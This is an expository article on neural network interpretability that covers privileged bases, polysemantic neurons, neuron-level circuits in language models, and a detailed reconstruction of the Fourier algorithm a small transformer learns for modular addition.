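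*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse when the whole parameter space is rotated. This seems to conflict with the normal training of the models with rotated residual streams. The results probably differ because the rotations differ in scope. Rotating the whole space mixes weights from different layers, and rotating each layer's weights separately did less harm in the same experiments. Adam can benefit from the basis in which the weights are stored even if the model doesn't depend on particular axes in its residual stream.

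Training can also privilege an axis that has no meaning. The outlier coordinates in pretrained models appear whatever text the model receives, so the OrthoAdam paper suggests that they are by-products of the optimiser and don't correspond to meaningful features of the text.

### Moving the nonlinearity to other axes

In an ordinary MLP, the neuron axes and the axes of the nonlinearity coincide, so when features line up with neurons, we cannot tell which set of axes is responsible. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by applying tanh along chosen directions that were mostly not the neuron axes. The layer computes tanh(x · bᵢ)bᵢ for each direction bᵢ and sums the results. When the bᵢ are the neuron axes, this is ordinary elementwise tanh.

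Bird trained small *autoencoders*, networks that compress an image into a short list of activations and then reconstruct it, and examined the compressed layer. The method sweeps a narrow cone through the plane spanned by two of the chosen directions. In the main tests, the cone measured about 26 degrees from its centre to its edge. At each angle, the method records the fraction of activation vectors inside the cone. If the activations cluster around the chosen directions, this fraction peaks each time the cone passes over one of those directions.

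In trained networks, the peaks appeared at the directions of the nonlinearity or opposite them, while untrained networks had hardly any peaks. Bird also compared three sets of axes in one network with 10 neurons and 20 chosen directions. The chosen directions gave a clear signal, random directions gave none, and the neuron axes gave one small peak that Bird considers insignificant. The representations in these networks therefore aligned with particular directions because of the nonlinearity, not because of the neurons as such.

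Bird excluded several other explanations by using gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam and leaving out normalisation and weight decay. Bird also put no activation function before the compressed layer, so the clustering could not simply be the shape of tanh's output and must have come from changes in the weights that feed the layer. But the alignment was uneven, with the peak holding about 90% of the images in some planes and close to none in many others.

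In a follow-up, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared elementwise tanh with a version that has no preferred axes. The second function shrinks the whole vector according to its length and leaves its direction alone:

tanh(‖x‖) x/‖x‖

The two functions are identical along any single neuron axis. Activations tended to gather into discrete clusters with the elementwise function and remained continuous with the other. This fits the rotation tests on image classifiers, where rotation made interpretable units rarer only in layers with an activation function. All of Bird's networks are small, and language models also contain other influences that depend on the axes, including Adam, so it is unclear how strong the alignment would be there.

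### One axis, several meanings

The commutation argument distinguishes neuron axes from other directions, but a neuron can still be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features of the input.

Neurons in the open language model Llama 3.1 8B can take negative as well as positive values. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe one that is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural nouns and verbs in other languages. They describe each neuron's positive and negative values separately, which helps here but not when unrelated features push a neuron in the same direction.

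Polysemantic neurons can arise from *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Suppose that two ReLU neurons have to represent three features, each either present or absent. Feature 1 produces the activations (1, 0), feature 2 produces (0, 1) and feature 3 produces (1, 1). As long as only one feature is present at a time, the next layer can tell them apart:

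ReLU(h₁ − h₂) is 1 only for feature 1

ReLU(h₂ − h₁) is 1 only for feature 2

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) is 1 only for feature 3

Each neuron responds to two of the three features, even though ReLU privileges its axis. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the activations are (1, 1), the same as for feature 3. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

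A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. In the p = 5 layer, each of the two neurons mixed a cosine with a sine even though there were only two features to represent. That layer had no ReLU, so nothing favoured one set of axes over another.

Several neurons may also represent the same feature. Bird repeatedly found units in an image autoencoder that seemed to distinguish sky or water from woodland, although the examples were hand-picked and the labels subjective. In the modular-addition transformer, most neurons respond mainly to one frequency, but many neurons share each frequency. An analyst who removes one of these neurons may see little change and wrongly conclude that the feature does not matter.

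### Neurons or learned features in language models

Polysemanticity is the main reason many researchers stopped using neurons to trace *circuits*, the small sets of connected units that account for a particular behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built circuits from the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), models that reconstruct activations using a few directions from a large learned set. Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, which learn a similar set of features to replace the computation of the MLPs. Arora and colleagues argue that this work did not test neurons fairly.

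Arora and colleagues' main test is subject-verb agreement, on a benchmark from Marks and colleagues. Given "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should give "have" a higher logit than "has". They scored each unit by its estimated effect on the difference between the two logits, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit and set all the others to their average values. *Faithfulness* is the share of the original logit difference that the circuit preserves, measured from a baseline in which every unit has its average value. *Completeness* is the share that remains when only the circuit is removed. A good circuit has a faithfulness near 1 and a completeness near 0.

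The comparison depends heavily on where one measures the MLP. Earlier work used the MLP's output as its neuron baseline. In the modular-addition transformer, the activations h have 512 values, while the output W_out h has only 128. The output's coordinates are residual-stream axes, and no elementwise operation has acted on them.

Suppose a behaviour depends on a single neuron. The neuron adds its activation times one column of W_out to the residual stream, and nearly all of that column's 128 entries are usually non-zero. A circuit made of activations needs one unit to preserve the neuron's effect, whereas a circuit made of output coordinates may need most of the 128. The computation is equally simple in both cases, but counting output coordinates makes it look spread out.

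Llama's MLPs use a different nonlinearity, which also acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of activations in Llama were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs. Switching from outputs to activations was enough on its own to close much of the gap between neurons and SAE features. Two of Google's Gemma 2 models gave similar results. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that activations give smaller circuits because they have a privileged basis, which fits the evidence about nonlinearities well.

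A better scoring method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. The earlier method, integrated gradients, estimates a unit's effect by averaging gradients as its activation moves from one value to another. RelP replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear approximations around the given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and Arora and colleagues estimate that around 100 are enough to control the behaviour. They count the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two units. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, so part of the earlier advantage of learned features apparently came from the scoring method.

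This is good evidence that such comparisons should include neurons, but weaker evidence that neurons are generally as good as learned features, since the benchmark consists of four short sentence templates with 40 held-out pairs each. The SAEs also came from published collections and covered MLP outputs, attention layer outputs and the residual stream, not the MLP activations themselves. Arora and colleagues note that Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders with neurons chosen by activation size, not by a gradient-based score.

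The size of a circuit also depends on whether one counts units by their absolute contributions or by their net effect. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that some units raise the logit of the predicted token while others lower it. Suppose one unit contributes +5, twenty contribute +1 each and twenty contribute −1 each. The last forty cancel out, so the first unit accounts for the whole net effect of 5. But the absolute contributions total 45, and it takes 37 units to reach 90% of that. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin found that the usual absolute count gives thousands of units for one prediction, while 53 units carry 90% of the net effect.

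Oskin set all but eight units (MLP neurons and attention channels) at the current position to zero, and the model still produced the same token. Keeping eight random units instead never produced that token in 115 predictions. These counts exclude computation at earlier positions in the text. When Oskin counts everything a prediction draws on, the total is 1–3% of the model, which is many units in a large model.

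Even a small circuit can be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found 257 neurons with high scores. They hand-picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most cases. That neuron has a fairly clear role, but their diagram of the Dallas circuit leaves out the 234 neurons they did not pick. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and call for principled ways to group them.

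## How Fourier structure was found in a grokked transformer

The 512 neurons of the modular-addition transformer fall into interpretable groups, but researchers saw these groups only after changing the basis on the input side. Nanda and colleagues trained this one-layer network, with p = 113, on the full training set at every step, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. They left out layer normalisation, which made the network easier to analyse. The saved checkpoints are public. Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, re-ran the one from epoch 40,000 and confirmed that it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly.

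### From circles to frequencies

Earlier researchers found the first visual clue when they compressed the embeddings of networks trained on modular arithmetic to two dimensions and saw the numbers fall on circles. Tom Lieberum, one of Nanda's co-authors, then built a minimal version of the task and noticed that the activations were periodic. A 113 × 113 heatmap of a neuron's activations shows the same pattern repeating at regular intervals along both axes. Nanda recalls the next idea as "this looks periodic, let's apply a Fourier transform and see what happens".

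The embedding is the simplest place to look for Fourier structure. Each of its 128 coordinates is a function of a, with one value for each of the 113 numbers. Writing these functions as sums of cosines and sines gives 128 cosine coefficients and 128 sine coefficients for each frequency. The norm of these 256 coefficients measures how much the embedding uses that frequency. In the trained embedding, only six of the 56 frequencies had a norm much above zero. Only five of these mattered in later parts of the network, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the *key frequencies*.

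The same frequencies appeared later in the network. The first head's attention to *a* repeated at frequency 35, and the first neuron's activation repeated at frequency 42. The logits can be expanded in 12,769 products of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b*, but only 20 of these products had coefficients of significant size. These were the four products of a cosine or sine in *a* with a cosine or sine in *b*, at each of the five key frequencies.

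This periodicity suggests that the network computes with waves, but it does not show how. An alternative algorithm called Pizza uses the same kinds of waves in a different way, so to identify the computation, an analyst has to propose an algorithm and compare it with the weights.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

Let w = 2πk/p for one key frequency k. In the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues propose, the embedding first turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is easy for a network, because the embedding has to store only 113 values of each wave. The attention heads and neurons then multiply these waves and combine the products:

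cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Next, the output weights compare the sum with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

Here cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c, so the network can store them as weights, and the whole step is linear. Finally, the network adds the results for all the key frequencies, each with its own positive weight αₖ:

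logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum, 1, when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since wp = 2πk is k turns, adding or subtracting p doesn't change any cosine in the sum, so they all equal 1 when c is the remainder of a + b. In terms of the clock, the network rotates a hand by the angle for a, then by the angle for b, then back by the angle for c, and the hand returns to its starting position only if c is correct.

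### A small sum by hand

Take p = 7 and the sum 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency k = 1, the angle w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The embedding supplies

cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975

cos(4w) = −0.901, sin(4w) = −0.434

The addition formulas then give

cos(9w) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(9w) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

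These are also the cosine and sine of 2w, so the reduction from 9 to 2 has already happened. For the candidate c = 2, the score is (−0.223)² + 0.975² = 1. For c = 3, where cos(3w) = −0.901 and sin(3w) = 0.434, it is 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623. The full set of scores, with a second frequency added, is:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
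| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer's lead grows from 0.38 with one frequency to 1.60 with two, because the candidates that score close to it at one frequency score poorly at the other.

This matters much more when p = 113. With any single frequency, the best wrong answers score 0.998, so the correct answer leads by only about 0.0015, and the network would need very large weights to choose it confidently. At k = 14, the best wrong answers are 8 places from the correct one, but at k = 35 those answers score −0.990. If all five key frequencies have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers, 16 places away, score about 2.59.

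### The ten readout directions

If the network uses this algorithm, its output weights should contain the waves cos(wc) and sin(wc). Nanda and colleagues looked for them in W_L, the matrix that turns the 512 activations into 113 logits. Each column of W_L gives one neuron's effect on all 113 candidates, so it is a function of c and has its own expansion in waves. They found

W_L ≈ Σₖ (cₖ uₖᵀ + sₖ vₖᵀ)

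where cₖ and sₖ are the lists of cosine and sine values over all 113 candidates, scaled to length 1. The vectors uₖ and vₖ have one entry per neuron, and Fuentes and colleagues write them as uₖ = W_Lᵀcₖ and vₖ = W_Lᵀsₖ. With five key frequencies, the sum has ten terms, so it has rank 10. What it leaves out is very small: its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is under 0.55% of the norm of W_L.

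The vectors uₖ and vₖ are the *readout directions*. The network's output depends on the activations h almost entirely through the ten dot products uₖ·h and vₖ·h. If the network uses the algorithm, these products should be multiples of cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)). This prediction tests the algorithm because the readout directions come from a transform over the answers c and are defined without reference to a or b.

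For the cosine direction at k = 14, the two largest terms were

u₁₄·h ≈ 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The addition formula requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these nearly meet that requirement. The single wave 44.1 cos(w(a + b)) explained 93.2% of the variance of u₁₄·h, the lowest figure among the ten directions; the highest was 98.2%. *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, a set of reading notes on the paper, suggests a more intuitive check. The inputs (8, 0) and (4, 4) have the same sum, so they should give the same dot product.

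Nanda and colleagues also fitted the formula directly to the logits. With only five adjustable numbers, the weights αₖ, it explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

### Where the products come from

The reading notes also include the objection that the readout directions show that the sum is present in the last layer, which one could have guessed from the network's perfect accuracy, but not how the network combined a with b. One could not have guessed from accuracy alone that the sum takes the form of waves at five frequencies. The objection is otherwise fair, because multiplying the waves is the hard part of the algorithm and a linear map cannot do it.

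One place where it can happen is attention, because a head multiplies its attention weights by the information it moves. In each head, the attention from the equals sign to a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

for one frequency, and this explained about 98% to 99% of the variance. In two of the heads, at frequencies 35 and 52, the information that the head moves also consists mostly of waves at that same frequency. Multiplying the two gives products of a wave in a and a wave in b.

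The other two heads instead work together to add the waves for a to the waves for b at all five frequencies. Both have attention patterns at frequency 42, but with opposite signs, so their attention weights on a add up to 1 for every input. They also move almost the same information, so the varying parts cancel. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to enlarge it.

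So the products at 14, 41 and 42 must come mainly from the neurons. ReLU can produce them from a plain sum of waves. By a standard identity,

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a + b)/2) cos(w(a − b)/2)

and ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2. The absolute value of a cosine repeats twice as often as the cosine itself, so |cos(w(a + b)/2)| contains the wave cos(w(a + b)). Working out the expansion, ReLU of this sum contains cos(w(a + b)) with a coefficient of about 0.27. It also contains an equal amount of cos(w(a − b)), which is useless for addition and has to cancel when the output weights combine many neurons.

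The neurons are consistent with this. Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's activation with nine terms at a single frequency: a constant, the cosine and sine of wa, the cosine and sine of wb, and the four products of a wa term with a wb term. For 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6%, the best-fitting frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Sorting these neurons by frequency gives five clusters. In the cluster for k = 14, which has 44 neurons, the corresponding columns of W_L consist almost entirely of the cosine and sine at frequency 14. The network therefore runs the algorithm five times in parallel, in largely separate groups of neurons.

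These formulas describe the network on whole-number inputs, and its neurons need not multiply accurately in between. A cosine and sine can be treated together as one complex number, and multiplying two complex numbers adds their angles. If one factor stays fixed and the other moves around a tiny circle, a true product also moves around a tiny circle. Fuentes and colleagues tested this by giving the network only one frequency of the embedding, varying it continuously and reading the result along uₖ and vₖ. The circles became ellipses, typically 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as wide. At k = 42, the map also reversed orientation, as a mirror does, at about 21% of the sampled points. They also tested whether the distortion was related to how strongly the network favoured the correct answer, using the checkpoint from epoch 9,400, and found almost no relation. The network never receives these in-between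 inputs, so the result is not evidence against the algorithm, but it shows that knowing the algorithm is not enough to predict how the neurons respond to arbitrary changes in their input.

### Causal tests

To check these fits, Nanda and colleagues ran the network with parts of it replaced or removed.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their nine-term approximations | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
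| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the neurons, at key frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the fitted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only 40 of the logits' 12,769 Fourier components, all at key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten readout directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten readout directions | 5.27 |

Guessing uniformly would give a loss of 4.73. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any one of the other 51 did not raise it.

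Several of these changes improved the network, which suggests that it contains the algorithm plus some other activity that slightly interferes with it. If the five cosines described the network's computation perfectly, replacing the logits with them would have left the loss unchanged. The nine-term replacement is the best evidence that the description matches the network as it is, because it raised the loss by only 3%.

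The last two rows are not fully independent. W_L is almost exactly a sum of ten terms, each of which depends on the activations only through one of the ten directions, so removing these directions was bound to remove nearly everything that the neurons contribute to the logits. The result confirms that W_L uses only about ten directions, but the evidence that the activations along them follow waves of a + b comes from the fits to uₖ·h and vₖ·h.

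On the podcast AXRP, Nanda explained that in the frequency ablations he first runs every input through the network and then removes frequencies from the resulting table. The removal therefore doesn't affect any later computation, whereas changing the inputs would. He called this a kind of weird thing to do and said it was reasonable to take issue with it.

### Other networks

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and all of them used the same algorithm with different key frequencies. For example, one used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all other frequencies lowered it to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The team also found variants of the algorithm in two-layer transformers, with other amounts of training data, and with p = 53 and p = 109.

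The clearest exceptions were networks trained with *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero during training, in place of weight decay. These networks generalised, but their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. Their embeddings had Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay. The coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. With the mildest dropout, the sum of cosines explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks needed more training, or that dropout forces them to keep spare copies of the computation.

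The algorithm also appears outside transformers. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network with a 256-dimensional hidden state on addition modulo 113. The network used six frequencies, and its output matrix needed only 12 components for perfect accuracy, two for each frequency. Removing any one frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing three reduced it to 87.3%, removing four reduced it to 28.3%, and removing all six reduced it to chance.

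This need not conflict with the transformer result, where every key frequency seemed necessary, because Rangamani measured accuracy and Nanda and colleagues measured loss. Loss rises as soon as the correct answer's lead shrinks, but accuracy falls only when a wrong answer overtakes the correct one. A frequency can therefore contribute to the network's confidence without being needed for the right answer.

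### Restricted and excluded loss

Test loss stays high for thousands of epochs before grokking, so it doesn't show what the network is learning in that time. Nanda and colleagues turned their frequency ablations into two measures they could compute at every checkpoint.

*Restricted loss* estimates how well the network would do if it relied on the Fourier algorithm alone. It is the loss after the logits are written as a sum of waves and every term is removed except the constant and the 20 products that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies.

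*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing a few should hardly affect them. If excluded loss rises while ordinary training loss stays low, the network has come to depend on the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it had memorised.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
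|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | low | high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network thus builds the general algorithm well before its test accuracy jumps. Until cleanup, the memorised solution adds such large errors to the logits for unseen pairs that the network does worse than guessing. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. Once the Fourier algorithm can answer the training pairs by itself, the memorised solution only makes the weights larger.

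The last two phases overlap. Nanda acknowledged on AXRP that restricted loss falls a good deal further during cleanup, so the network is still improving the algorithm while it discards the memorised answers. He also said the paper does not rigorously explain why cleanup is so abrupt. In the four other networks, memorisation also ended around 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times.

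### What an analyst needs to know first

Both measures depend on the key frequencies, which the researchers identified from the finished network, so they could track how the algorithm developed only after training had ended and they had worked out what the network learned. Nanda described this on AXRP as a major weakness, along with the lack of a threshold for predicting when grokking will occur.

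Nanda and colleagues mention that excluded loss can be used without knowing the key frequencies, by computing it separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value. But this still assumes that ordinary sines and cosines are the right functions. *The Discrete-Log Clock* describes a case where they are not. It used the same architecture and training settings for multiplication modulo 113, and the network grokked between about 9,000 and 14,000 epochs. The embedding's Gini coefficient was 0.07 in the ordinary Fourier basis, where no frequency stood out, and 0.58 in an input-side basis suited to multiplication, where there were four key frequencies. An analyst who tried only the ordinary Fourier basis would have had no key frequencies for calculating restricted loss, and might have concluded that the network had no simple structure.

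Steps other than choosing the basis also needed a person. Lieberum had to simplify the network and notice the periodicity, and Nanda had to recognise the products of waves as terms of the addition formulas. Nanda told AXRP that he spent a week and a half staring at the weights to work out the algorithm, and another week or two refining it. He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently. Once an analyst has both the waves and the formulas, the remaining work is mostly calculation, which consists of transforming W_L, computing the fits, and running the ablations on all 12,769 pairs.

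### Frequencies, directions and neurons

The Fourier transform acts on the input side of the activation table, so the Fourier basis is not an alternative to the neuron basis, which is on the activation side. The alternative to individual neurons is the set of ten readout directions, which are also on the activation side.

The neurons partly align with both the Fourier basis and the readout directions. In the cluster for k = 14, the Fourier transform reduces each neuron's 12,769 activations to about nine important coefficients. The readout directions u₁₄ and v₁₄ draw mainly on the 44 neurons in that cluster, and possibly to some extent on the 79 neurons that fit no single frequency well. An analyst who knows which neuron is active can therefore infer a lot about which frequency the network is using, but this does not isolate the quantity needed to compute the output. No single neuron can equal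 cos(w(a + b)), because a ReLU neuron is never negative and the cosine is negative for about half of the input pairs, so the network has to add some neurons' activations and subtract others.

The choice of weight penalty may affect this balance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight, which tends to make many weights exactly zero, none of the networks grokked. They speculate that this penalty makes the network sparser in the neuron basis and so less sparse in the Fourier basis, which would prevent it from learning the algorithm, but they did not test this explanation directly.

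Researchers can also look for the directions without assuming any waves. Rangamani used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular components ordered by size. In the recurrent network's output matrix, the 12 important components formed six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. This is good evidence for the Fourier description, because the decomposition does not use sines or cosines. The decomposition found a small subspace that contained the important activity, but in other layers it separated the frequencies within that subspace less cleanly. The largest component of the embedding, for example, mixed frequencies 47 and 29.

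The Fourier description still leaves some choice of axes. At each key frequency, uₖ and vₖ correspond to a cosine and a sine, but an analyst could shift both waves by the same phase, which would mix uₖ and vₖ without changing the logits. The axes are therefore a convention within the plane that the network's weights determine. The same ambiguity applies to probes fitted to predict these waves from the activations.

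## Which basis fits which operation

An input-side basis fits an operation when it turns the operation into something simple, and for many operations we can work out that basis before looking at any network. In the Fourier basis, a few frequencies describe a network that adds modulo 113, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* found no such pattern when it used the same basis to analyze a network that multiplies.

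### Shifts and waves

Adding a fixed number b to every a moves all the numbers b places around the circle. This shift scrambles a one-hot vector's entries but has a much simpler effect on waves. To see this, combine the cosine and sine of one frequency into a complex number:

χₖ(a) = cos(2πka/p) + i sin(2πka/p) = e^(2πika/p)

Exponents add, so

χₖ(a + b) = χₖ(b) χₖ(a)

The shift multiplies the wave by one number, χₖ(b). With p = 7 and k = 1, for example, adding 3 turns the wave's value by 154.3 degrees, whatever a is. Functions with this property are called *characters*. They *diagonalise* the shifts, meaning that in a basis of characters each shift's matrix has non-zero entries only on the diagonal. With real cosines and sines, a shift rotates each cosine-sine pair in its own plane and never mixes frequencies.

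Only the Fourier basis diagonalises the shifts. Suppose shifting a function f by one place multiplies it by a number λ, so that f(a + 1) = λf(a). Shifting p times returns f to itself, so λᵖ = 1. There are p such values of λ, and each determines f up to a constant factor, so the solutions are exactly the p Fourier waves. Wang and colleagues use this argument to derive the Fourier basis from the training data. For each fixed a, the pairs of b and the correct answer form a shift matrix, and the waves are the only vectors that every one of these matrices multiplies by a number.

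The same simplification applies to the output. The answer's one-hot vector is the *convolution* of the one-hot vectors for a and b. Its entry at t is the sum of the products of all pairs of entries, one from each vector, whose positions sum to t. Computing this directly takes 113 × 113 multiplications, but in the Fourier basis it takes only 113, one for each complex wave.

### How natural is the algorithm?

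Researchers disagree about how much this explains. One view is that the Fourier algorithm is unsurprising because the network receives two one-hot vectors, not two numbers. Its task is therefore a convolution, and the Fourier transform is essentially the only change of basis that simplifies every convolution at once.

An objection is that this argument proves too much. Ordinary addition of one-hot numbers, with no wrapping round, is also a convolution. Yet there is some evidence that networks trained on it place the numbers on a line and add their sizes. A simple formula shows why this would work. Give each candidate c the score

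2(a + b)c − c² = (a + b)² − (a + b − c)²

The right-hand side is highest at c = a + b. The left-hand side needs no product of a with b, only constants for each c, so the network can avoid the hardest step of the Fourier algorithm.

Ordinary addition is modular addition with a modulus larger than any sum in the data, so both tasks are convolutions. We can't predict from this alone whether a network will represent numbers on a line or a circle. If no training example wraps round, the line is the simpler solution, and it is ruled out only when some examples do wrap.

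The argument also came months after researchers had found the algorithm, so it would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict the basis for an operation that nobody had yet examined. Even a correct prediction would not explain why gradient descent finds the solution that the basis makes available.

### Why training might select waves

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights that solve modular addition. The network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input instead of applying ReLU. Each neuron has one frequency, with w = 2πk/p, and three phases. Its weights are cos(wa + φ₁) for the first number, cos(wb + φ₂) for the second and cos(wc + φ₃) for each candidate answer. If we write A = wa + φ₁ and B = wb + φ₂, the neuron computes

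(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A − B) + cos(A + B)

Only the last term depends on the sum a + b. Multiplying it by the output weight gives, among other terms,

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂ in every neuron, some terms peak at the correct answer in all neurons and add up. The other terms have random phases, so they mostly cancel when there are many neurons. Wider networks are therefore more accurate, although their extra neurons only repeat the same frequencies at new phases.

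Gromov then trained such networks by plain gradient descent, with a squared-error loss and no regularisation. They grokked, and their weights were close to this construction, with φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ strongly concentrated around zero. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) reports similar periodic weights in a network that adds four numbers modulo 11. These experiments show that training reaches a Fourier solution, but they don't explain why it reaches that kind of solution rather than another.

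Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, give one possible reason why networks learn weights that are sparse in frequency. The *margin* is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer, taken at the input pair where that lead is smallest. Scaling up the weights increases the margin, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. For a network with squared activations and at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 448 when p = 113, they prove that in every solution with the largest possible margin, each neuron uses a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. Weights that aren't sparse in frequency can also fit all the data, but with a smaller margin.

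The theorem has restrictive assumptions. The training set contains every input pair, so there are no unseen pairs to generalise to. The total size of the weights is defined unusually, as the sum of the cubed lengths of the neurons' weight vectors. The link to training comes from an older result that the best solutions of a regularised loss approach the largest margin as the penalty shrinks to zero, but gradient descent need not find those solutions. The prediction about frequencies also fails for the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used only five of the 56. The prediction about single neurons seems to hold more widely, since Morwani and colleagues also found single-frequency neurons in a ReLU network trained on addition modulo 71 with an ordinary penalty.

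He and colleagues analysed the training process itself, again with squared activations and every input pair, and starting from very small random weights. At first, each frequency in each neuron develops independently of the rest. Let α be the height of a neuron's input wave at one frequency, β the height of its output wave, and D the mismatch between their phases. (Both numbers share the same input weights here, so Gromov's condition becomes that the output phase is twice the input phase.) Then, approximately,

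dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

Meanwhile, D moves toward zero. Each height grows at a rate that depends on a product of heights, so a small early lead widens quickly. In the simpler equation dx/dt = x², for example, if one quantity starts at 1 and another at 0.9, the second has only reached about 8.3 when the first reaches 100. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery, because the winning frequency in each neuron is the one that happened to start with large heights and well-matched phases.

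This explains why a neuron ends up with one frequency and why the frequencies differ between training runs. The analysis covers only the early stage of training, while the weights are small. It seems relevant to ReLU networks because ReLU contains an even part, |x|/2. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with x², x⁴ or |x| in a trained network for p = 23, accuracy stayed at 100% on all pairs. With x or x³, which have no even part, accuracy fell to chance, about 4%.

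Wang and colleagues derive similar equations from an approximation that also depends on the squared term in the activation function's expansion around zero. This fits their finding that networks with tanh, which has no such term, generalised very poorly. In a small test with p = 7, about half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted that frequency for 93% of them. None of these analyses covers a network with attention.

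### Multiplication and the discrete logarithm

For multiplication, we need functions that satisfy ψ(ab) = ψ(a)ψ(b). Ordinary logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and a similar device works modulo a prime. Every prime p has at least one *primitive root*, a number g whose powers run through all the non-zero numbers before they repeat. The *discrete logarithm* of a is the exponent that gives a. For p = 7, we can take g = 3:

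| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

We can multiply 4 by 5 by adding their exponents, which are also 4 and 5, to get 9. The exponents repeat every p − 1 = 6 steps, so 9 is equivalent to 3, which is the exponent of 6 in the table. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7. Zero has no discrete logarithm, so it needs a separate rule, which is that any product with zero is zero.

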